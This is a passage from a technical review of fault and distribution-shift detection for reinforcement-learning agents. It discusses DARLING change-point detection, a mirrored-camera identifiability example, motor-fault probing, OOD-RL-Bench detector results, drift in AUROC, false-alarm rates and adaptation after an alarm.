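Judging whole stretches of observations protects against scattered false alarms. If 5% of normal observations cross the threshold independently, 64 out of 128 will practically never do so. But a policy that reaches a new part of a game can make many observations unusual at once. The framework might then discard experience the agent could learn something new from.

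The method suits a fleet of robots in which some cameras are faulty. A single robot with a permanently damaged camera has no clean data left, so a perfect detector would leave it nothing to learn from.

### A frozen reference policy and change points

Instead of updating the reference data, an engineer can keep one policy frozen and run it at intervals while the main policy learns. If the frozen policy's observations change, learning isn't the cause. This works only if the frozen policy's episodes start under comparable conditions, it visits the states where a change matters, and running it is safe and practical.

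Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, apply this idea to environments that change abruptly at unknown moments, called change points. DARLING is a wrapper for any learning algorithm designed for an unchanging environment. Its reference policy simply chooses actions at random. In environments with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Make one episode in every 1/α (rounded up) a probing episode. In all other episodes, let the learner act and learn as usual.
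2. In a probing episode, choose each action with equal probability, and do not give the data to the learner.
3. For each combination of state, action and step number, keep a list of the rewards received. For each possible next state, keep another list, adding a 1 if that state followed and a 0 if it did not.
4. After every new entry, test whether the mean of the list has changed at some point.
5. If any test raises an alarm, reset the learner and empty all the lists at the end of the episode.

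The experiments used a generalised likelihood ratio test. It measures how much better two means fit a list of n entries than a single mean does, with one mean for the entries before the best dividing point and one for those after. The test raises an alarm if the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches log(n^(3/2)/δ). Gerogiannis and colleagues set δ to 1/√T, where T is the total number of episodes.

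They prove that, with a suitable learner, the reward lost to changes grows almost as slowly as any algorithm could achieve if two conditions hold. Changes must be far enough apart for the tests to collect data in between, and random actions must reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. The second condition is demanding because random actions may rarely reach some states. If reaching the end of a corridor takes ten correct choices between two actions, only about one probing episode in 1,000 gets there.

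In simulations with 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than all competing methods on ten benchmarks. Its design also corrects a weakness of an earlier method, MASTER. The researchers calculated that MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm.

DARLING's own probing schedule may also be too sparse, however. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the theorem sets the initial probing frequency at

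α = √(SAH)/(2√T log²T).

For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 50,000 episodes, this gives one probing episode in about 3,700, or 14 in the whole run. Even a list that switches perfectly from 0s to 1s needs at least 14 entries to trigger the test. With two actions, it would get at most about 7, so the detector would almost certainly never raise an alarm.

Gerogiannis and colleagues say they set the frequency by this theorem, and their environments averaged up to 659 changes per run. If they used the formula as written in environments of roughly this size, most of DARLING's advantage probably came from the learning algorithm inside it. The frequency increases after each restart, but the first restart requires an alarm.

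*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests whether the optimal action values change over time. These values are the returns that the best possible policy would earn after each action, so they do not depend on how much the agent has learned. The test is designed to detect both abrupt and gradual changes.

Neither method separates a sensor fault from a change in the world. DARLING treats the agent's observation as the state, so a faulty sensor would look like a new transition rule. A change in either the rewards or the transitions can change the optimal values.

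### The mirrored camera

A sensor change and a change in the world can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left or right and sees its position through a camera. If the starting probabilities reverse and the camera image becomes mirrored at the same time, the agent appears to start on each side as often as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts on the left | 70% | 30% |
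| Camera image | Correct | Mirrored |
| Camera shows "left" | 70% | 70% |
| Agent is on the left and camera shows "left" | 70% | 0% |
| Agent is on the right and camera shows "left" | 0% | 70% |

Anyone who knew the true positions would see the change in the last two rows. The camera images show "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so no test on these starting images can detect the change, however many images it uses. Wibowo and colleagues point out that changes in two components never cancel in the joint distribution of states and observations. They can appear to cancel only when part of the interaction is hidden.

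The change becomes visible once the agent moves. Suppose the command "right" always takes the agent to the right side. Before the change, the camera shows "right" after this command. After the change, the agent still moves to the right, but the camera shows "left".

Even this does not prove that the camera is at fault. Suppose the camera and the starting probabilities are normal, but someone has swapped the motor's wires, so the command "right" moves the agent left. The camera again shows "left" at the start 70% of the time, and "left" after the command "right". Every sequence of commands produces the same images in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart from the camera alone, but it could with a touch sensor on the right wall.

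Wibowo and colleagues leave for future work how to identify an unknown source and when the data make this possible.

### Probing actions and trusted sensors

Passive data can distinguish two causes only if they lead to different observations under the current policy. If they do not, the agent may be able to take a probing action after which the observations would differ. If the two causes would produce the same observations after every action, as with the wind and the drifting sensor, the agent needs additional information, such as a reading from a sensor known to be reliable.

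*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies changes that require probing. It calls a fault dormant if the current policy produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories with and without the fault. Waiting longer then provides no information about it. For example, a motor may lose strength while the robot performs a task that doesn't use that motor.

Their method applies short test movements to individual motors. For each test, it predicts the response of a healthy motor and of one with a known loss of strength. Let h be the difference between these predictions, and r the difference between the actual response and the healthy prediction. The score is

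S = (r · h)/‖h‖,

which is high if the response deviates in the direction that the fault would cause. The method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor is faulty. It then chooses the next test by weighing the expected benefit for future tasks against the cost of the test.

The table gives the share of faults detected on six simulated robots.

| Robot | Random tests | Best of seven other methods | Nguyen and Huynh |
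|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Hopper | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |

Choosing the tests carefully helped a great deal on four of the robots, while random tests were enough for the Hopper and the Swimmer. Every method missed most faults on the Humanoid. The detection rates cover only trials with a fault, so they do not show how often each method raised a false alarm.

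The experiments varied only motor strength, and the method assumes that at most one motor has changed. Limiting the possible causes in this way makes the diagnosis manageable, but it leaves out sensor faults. If a joint seems to move half as far as commanded, its motor may have lost half its strength, or its position sensor may be reporting half the true movement. Nguyen and Huynh's method would attribute the problem to the motor in both cases. To find out which has failed, an engineer could measure the joint's angle with a separate instrument.

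## How well the detectors work

An engineer choosing a detector needs to know how well its scores separate faulty steps from normal ones, how soon it raises an alarm, and how often its alarms are false. AUROC measures only the first, and published values come from many different tasks and faults. Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench to measure all three on the same data, with eight detectors and nine faults.

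### One lander and nine faults

The test task is LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The agent observes its position, speed, tilt and rate of turn, plus a flag for each leg that is 1 if the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. At each step it fires one of three engines or none. The same DQN policy, frozen after 210,000 training steps, controlled the spacecraft in every episode. Its average return was about 230, which is high enough to count as solving the task.

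Mittag and colleagues fitted all the detectors on the same 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. They then tested the detectors on 20 more episodes for each fault. In each of these episodes, the fault began at step 166 and lasted for the remaining 334 steps.

Five of the faults change only the recording of a finished episode. Two of these are Gaussian noise and delay. Of the other three, dropout sets random readings to zero, a "correlation break" shuffles a channel's readings in time, and a "regime switch" shifts all the readings and widens their spread. The remaining four faults act while the lander is flying. A stuck actuator repeats an old engine command, and scaled dynamics make every change in the state larger than normal. One variant of scaled dynamics applies the scaling only when the policy fires the main engine, and another builds it up over 200 steps.

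The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. If a detector raised no alarm in an episode, its delay counts as 334 steps.

| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Recording | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Recording | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Recording | Window features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
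| Regime switch | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | Live flight | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Scaled dynamics, main engine only | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Scaled dynamics, gradual | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The next table averages each detector's results over the nine faults. Its last column shows the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

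| Detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Window features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

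Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly a stretch of an episode moves away from the most similar stretch of normal data. PEDM, which scores errors in predicting the next observation, had the best average AUROC, at 0.874. Choosing the best detector for each fault would raise the average only to 0.893, and would require knowing the fault in advance.

The near-perfect result for noise is partly due to how obvious the noise was. The noise affected all eight channels, including the leg flags, which are normally exactly 0 or 1, so checking whether the flags were whole numbers would have detected it. The noise may also have been strong. Its standard deviation is the channel's standard deviation multiplied by a severity setting between 0 and 1. The main result for scaled dynamics matches the one at severity 0.8, and if the noise had the same setting, it would make the variance of successive differences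 65 times as large for the earlier signal with correlation 0.99.

The correlation break is also easier to detect than its name suggests, because shuffling a channel in time makes its readings jump from step to step. A detector can find the fault from these jumps without comparing channels, so detecting it does not show that window features can detect a mismatch between channels whose readings are still in order.

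Weaker faults are harder to detect, as Mittag and colleagues show for scaled dynamics. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when each change in the state was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when it was 1.15 times. The paper doesn't report how AUROC varies with the strength of noise.

### Scores that drift in normal episodes

Detector scores that drift during normal episodes can distort AUROC. Many tests compare the scores after a fault begins with earlier scores from the same episode, so a score that normally rises over time seems to detect the fault. For example, if a score has a standard deviation of 1 and its average rises by 1 in the later part of every normal episode, this comparison gives an AUROC of 0.76 even without a fault.

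To measure the effect of drift, Mittag and colleagues scored normal episodes as if a fault had begun at step 166. The AUROC should have been 0.5, but it was 0.81 for Lyapunov divergence and between 0.64 and 0.68 for five other detectors. It was 0.38 for kernel density, so drift would make that detector look worse than it is.

They therefore compared scores at matched time steps. For a fault in a recording, they compared each score after step 166 with the score at the same step of the unaltered recording. For a live fault, they flew a second episode with the same random seed but no fault, and used its scores for the comparison. All the AUROC values in the tables above come from this method. Matching the time steps lowered the average AUROC for Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, which is close to chance, and for PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874.

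The benchmark also includes an adjusted score, which corrects for drift by subtracting the AUROC on normal episodes from the ordinary AUROC and adding 0.5. Applied to the averages, this formula gives PEDM a score between 0.75 and 0.80, well below its matched result. The adjusted score is less accurate because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so drift adds little to an already high score and subtracting the full amount removes too much.

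Drift may also have affected the results for DEXTER and DEEDEE. Nasvytis and colleagues labelled the steps before a random moment in each episode as normal and the later steps as anomalous, and Aljaafari and colleagues did the same. Nasvytis and colleagues also report an AUROC below 0.5 as 1 minus its value, which makes the problem worse because drift in either direction then looks like detection. PEDM's AUROC was only about 0.5 on Reacher with 2-step noise, so its scores probably drifted little there, but other detectors' scores may drift on the same task.

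Matching an episode with a fault-free copy removes the drift and shows how much information the scores contain. A deployed robot has no such copy of its current episode, so an engineer still has to set a threshold that works despite the drift.

### Good ranking, late alarms

PEDM had the best average AUROC but took 272 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm. AUROC measures only how often a faulty step scores higher than a normal one, whereas an alarm requires the score to pass a fixed threshold. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at its highest score on normal data held out from training.

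If the threshold is set at the highest score seen in normal operation, a few unusual but harmless moments can make it very high. Suppose the score is normally 1 but jumps to 50 for one time step when a leg touches the ground. If a fault raises the score from 1 to 10, nearly every faulty step scores higher than nearly every normal one, so the AUROC is close to 1. But the fault never triggers the alarm, because the threshold is 50.

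The choice of detector depends on how quickly the engineer needs an alarm. For scaled dynamics, window features had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

Nasvytis and colleagues got a similar result with a different alarm rule, a CUSUM on PEDM's scores. When they added a large constant error to the actions, PEDM's AUROC was 1.00 on Cartpole and 0.98 on Reacher. The alarm came after 1.1 steps on Cartpole but 192 on Reacher, where about 200 meant no alarm.

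A short detection delay can be as misleading as a high AUROC. In OOD-RL-Bench, a detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than the delays of seven of the eight detectors. When the fault was delayed observations, the detector using window features had the shortest detection delay, 73 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533. Many of its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began.

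The false-alarm column avoids this problem because it fixes the share of faulty steps that the detector has to catch. To catch 95% of steps with delayed observations, even PEDM would flag 85% of normal steps. Window features would catch 95% of steps with Gaussian noise without flagging any normal steps.

### False alarms over a whole episode

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one step can be very high for an episode. If 1% of normal steps pass the threshold and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 334 steps is

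1 − 0.99³³⁴ ≈ 0.97.

Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. If the score changed only every ten steps, there would be about 33 independent scores and the chance would be 28%, but each false alarm would last ten steps.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose one episode in 100 has a fault and the detector always finds it. With the 1% per-step threshold, 100 episodes produce about 96 false alarms and one true one. If the false-alarm rate were instead 1% per *episode* and the detector found 95% of faults, about half of its alarms would be true.

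An engineer can set a threshold for whole episodes, as in DEXTER+C, by choosing a value that the score passes at some point in only 1% of normal episodes. This allows for drift and dependence between steps, because the recorded episodes contain both. Reaching 1% takes 99 normal episodes. With only 30, the strictest threshold that the data support is the highest score in any of them, and a new normal episode will exceed it with probability 1/31, or about 3%.

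The stricter threshold delays the alarm. The table is for independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault that raises their mean by 1 or 2. The CUSUM's slack is half that rise.

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm in 334 steps | Average wait, mean rises by 2 | Average wait, mean rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 1% per step | 97% | 3 steps | 11 steps |
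| Single score, 1% per episode | 1% | 45 steps | 770 steps |
| CUSUM, 1% per episode | 1% | 5 steps | 17 steps |

A detector that applies the episode threshold to single scores would usually not detect the smaller fault until after the episode had ended. Accumulating the scores removes most of this delay if the scores are nearly independent.

A strict threshold would probably add few detection errors for the noise in OOD-RL-Bench, because the faulty and normal scores hardly overlapped. It would add far more for delay and for scaled dynamics.

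Nasvytis and colleagues report that on Reacher, two statistical change detectors nearly always raised their alarm in the first few steps of an episode. The noise changed later, at a random moment, so most of these alarms must have been false.

### Noise that the policy never acted on

The most important limitation of OOD-RL-Bench for studying observation noise is that Mittag and colleagues added the noise to recordings. The policy had chosen all its actions from clean readings, so the lander flew normally. In a closed-loop test, the policy would act on the noisy readings, and its mistakes would change the states it visited.

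These mistakes can make a fault easier to detect. In the earlier cart example, with k = 1, random pushes of variance 1 and an exact sensor, the readings have variance 1. Adding noise of variance 1 to a recording of them raises this to 2. In a live test, where the cart acts on the noisy readings, the variance of its position also doubles, so the variance of the readings reaches 3. If the alarm limits are set so that 5% of normal readings fall outside them, 17% of readings would fall outside in the altered recording and 26% in the live test.

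Feedback can also hide a fault that is obvious in a recording. The cautious cart's policy kept its drifting reading almost normal. The same drift added to a recording would move the reading by 0.5 after 500 steps, enough for even a simple detector to find.

For independent noise, a closed-loop test would probably not change the conclusion. In the experiments by Haider and colleagues, the policy acted on the noisy readings, and PEDM still detected the noise almost perfectly. Neither they nor Nasvytis and colleagues tested a delay, so their results don't show whether the figure of 0.697 for the delay would hold in a closed-loop test. The delay might be much easier to detect if the lander started to swing, as the cart did under the threshold policy.

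Kernel density had the highest AUROC for the stuck actuator, even though it uses only the state and not the engine command. Mittag and colleagues explain that the stuck engine quickly took the lander into unusual states.

A closed-loop test would also show whether the alarm comes in time. The altered recordings can't show this, because every flight in them ends as it would have without the fault. If noisy readings made the lander crash after 50 steps, an alarm after 272 steps would be too late.

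Mittag and colleagues defend the use of recordings because every detector then scores the same data, so differences between detectors cannot come from differences in control. But all eight detectors could also score the same live flight, as they did for the four live faults. Recordings do provide an exact fault-free copy for comparison. After a live fault, the faulty and fault-free flights diverge, so comparing them measures the fault's consequences as well as the fault itself.

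All the results also come from one environment and one policy. A policy that landed more slowly or used its engines less would produce different normal data, and the detectors' ranking might change. Each observation is eight clean numbers, a much easier input than camera images. Mittag and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a general ranking of detectors. With only 20 episodes per fault, a difference like 0.730 versus 0.720 is weak evidence that one detector is better.

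### How realistic the faults are

Müller, Illium and colleagues argued in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most tests in the field were ordinary pattern-recognition problems in which reinforcement learning "merely serves as the data source". For example, they criticised the Atari tests of activation distances, in which some of the abnormal images came from a different game. A standard image detector could probably find those images without any information about the agent or its actions.

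They also argue that simple noise is easy to anticipate, that robust training can deal with it, and that detecting it may not be worthwhile. This goes too far, because training can't always make noise harmless, as the collapse in the experiments of Glossop and colleagues showed.

Müller and colleagues want future tests to use anomalies that belong to the task, such as road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs for a self-driving car, and environments that keep changing. Detectors should work without rewards, raise few false alarms and react quickly. Designers should also decide what the agent does after an alarm.

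Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of simple control tasks and corrupted the images in visual ones. Danesh and Fern (2021) proposed another set of benchmark tests in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. Müller and colleagues call these tests a first step but describe them as based only on noise. According to Aljaafari and colleagues, the tests also included wind, changed gravity and changes to the agent's body, so the criticism applies to only part of the benchmark.

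Later studies meet the 2022 criticism's demands about measurement better than its demand for realism. Haider, who co-wrote that criticism, later tested PEDM on robots with altered bodies and actions. Nasvytis and colleagues used correlated noise that the policy acted on and measured how long detection took. Mittag and colleagues added live faults and reported both false alarms and delays. But all these faults are simple formulas that the researchers chose in advance, and none resembles a road worker stepping into the lane. The original complaint also applies closely to the five altered recordings in OOD-RL-Bench, because the agent's only role in them is to produce the data.

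### What an alarm is good for

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop or hand over control. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road, and Müller and colleagues suggest switching to a more cautious policy or to a human. These responses don't require the detector to identify the fault, but they have drawbacks. If half of all alarms are true, stopping is worthwhile when an undetected fault would do more than twice as much harm as a stop. If only one alarm in 97 is true, the fault would have to do more than 97 times as much harm.

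Continuing the task under the new conditions is harder than detecting the change. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested this with a simulated two-legged walker that plans its movements from camera images. The walker's return fell to about 26 when its torso was three or five times heavier than in training, which is a change in the physics rather than the sensor. Doubling the joint damping did little harm, and the walker still earned 976.

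The detector used a separate, frozen network to turn short image sequences into features, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of those features from normal ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected more than 95% of cases at every torso mass, including three masses Zhao had not used to calibrate it.

Using this information to improve walking was much harder. Penalising plans that led to unfamiliar states didn't help, because the planner had no better plan to choose. Retraining the controller on the heavier torso reduced its return with the normal torso by 20 in one set of tests and 50 in another. Applying a single correction in all conditions reduced the return under normal conditions by 410.

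Zhao then left the controller unchanged and trained a small additional network, or "expert", for each of the two heavier torsos. The experts learned from pairs of more and less successful actions. If the image features are closest to those of a known torso mass c, its expert adds a correction to the controller's action:

a = a_base + Δa_c.

If the features look normal, the controller acts alone. Over 30 paired episodes per condition, the experts raised the return with a heavy torso by 5 to 8 points, a statistically significant gain for both masses in both sets of episodes. They did not significantly change the normal return. Even with a return of 32 or 33 instead of 26, the walker can hardly walk. On a running task with a different robot, the gains at five times the normal mass were 5 and 11 points.

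Detection was sometimes harder than the title suggests. With motors at 30% of their normal gear ratio, the return fell to about 63, yet the rule that chose between the experts classified 46% of cases as normal. An expert trained for this fault lowered the return by a further 17 points, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The heavier torso may have been easy to detect because the walker was already failing. With a return of 26, it had probably fallen over, and images of a fallen robot look abnormal whatever caused the fall. The study reports no detection delay, so it doesn't show whether an alarm would have come before the fall.

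The detector also could not distinguish between torso masses. Zhao tried eight methods of separating known shifts from new ones, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. Such an alarm is enough reason to stop the robot but gives little help in choosing a correction.

Some sensor faults may be easier to correct for than a heavier body, because the old policy still works once its readings are corrected. Once the engineer has ruled out a steady wind as the cause of the cart's drift, the software can subtract the estimated sensor bias without changing the policy.
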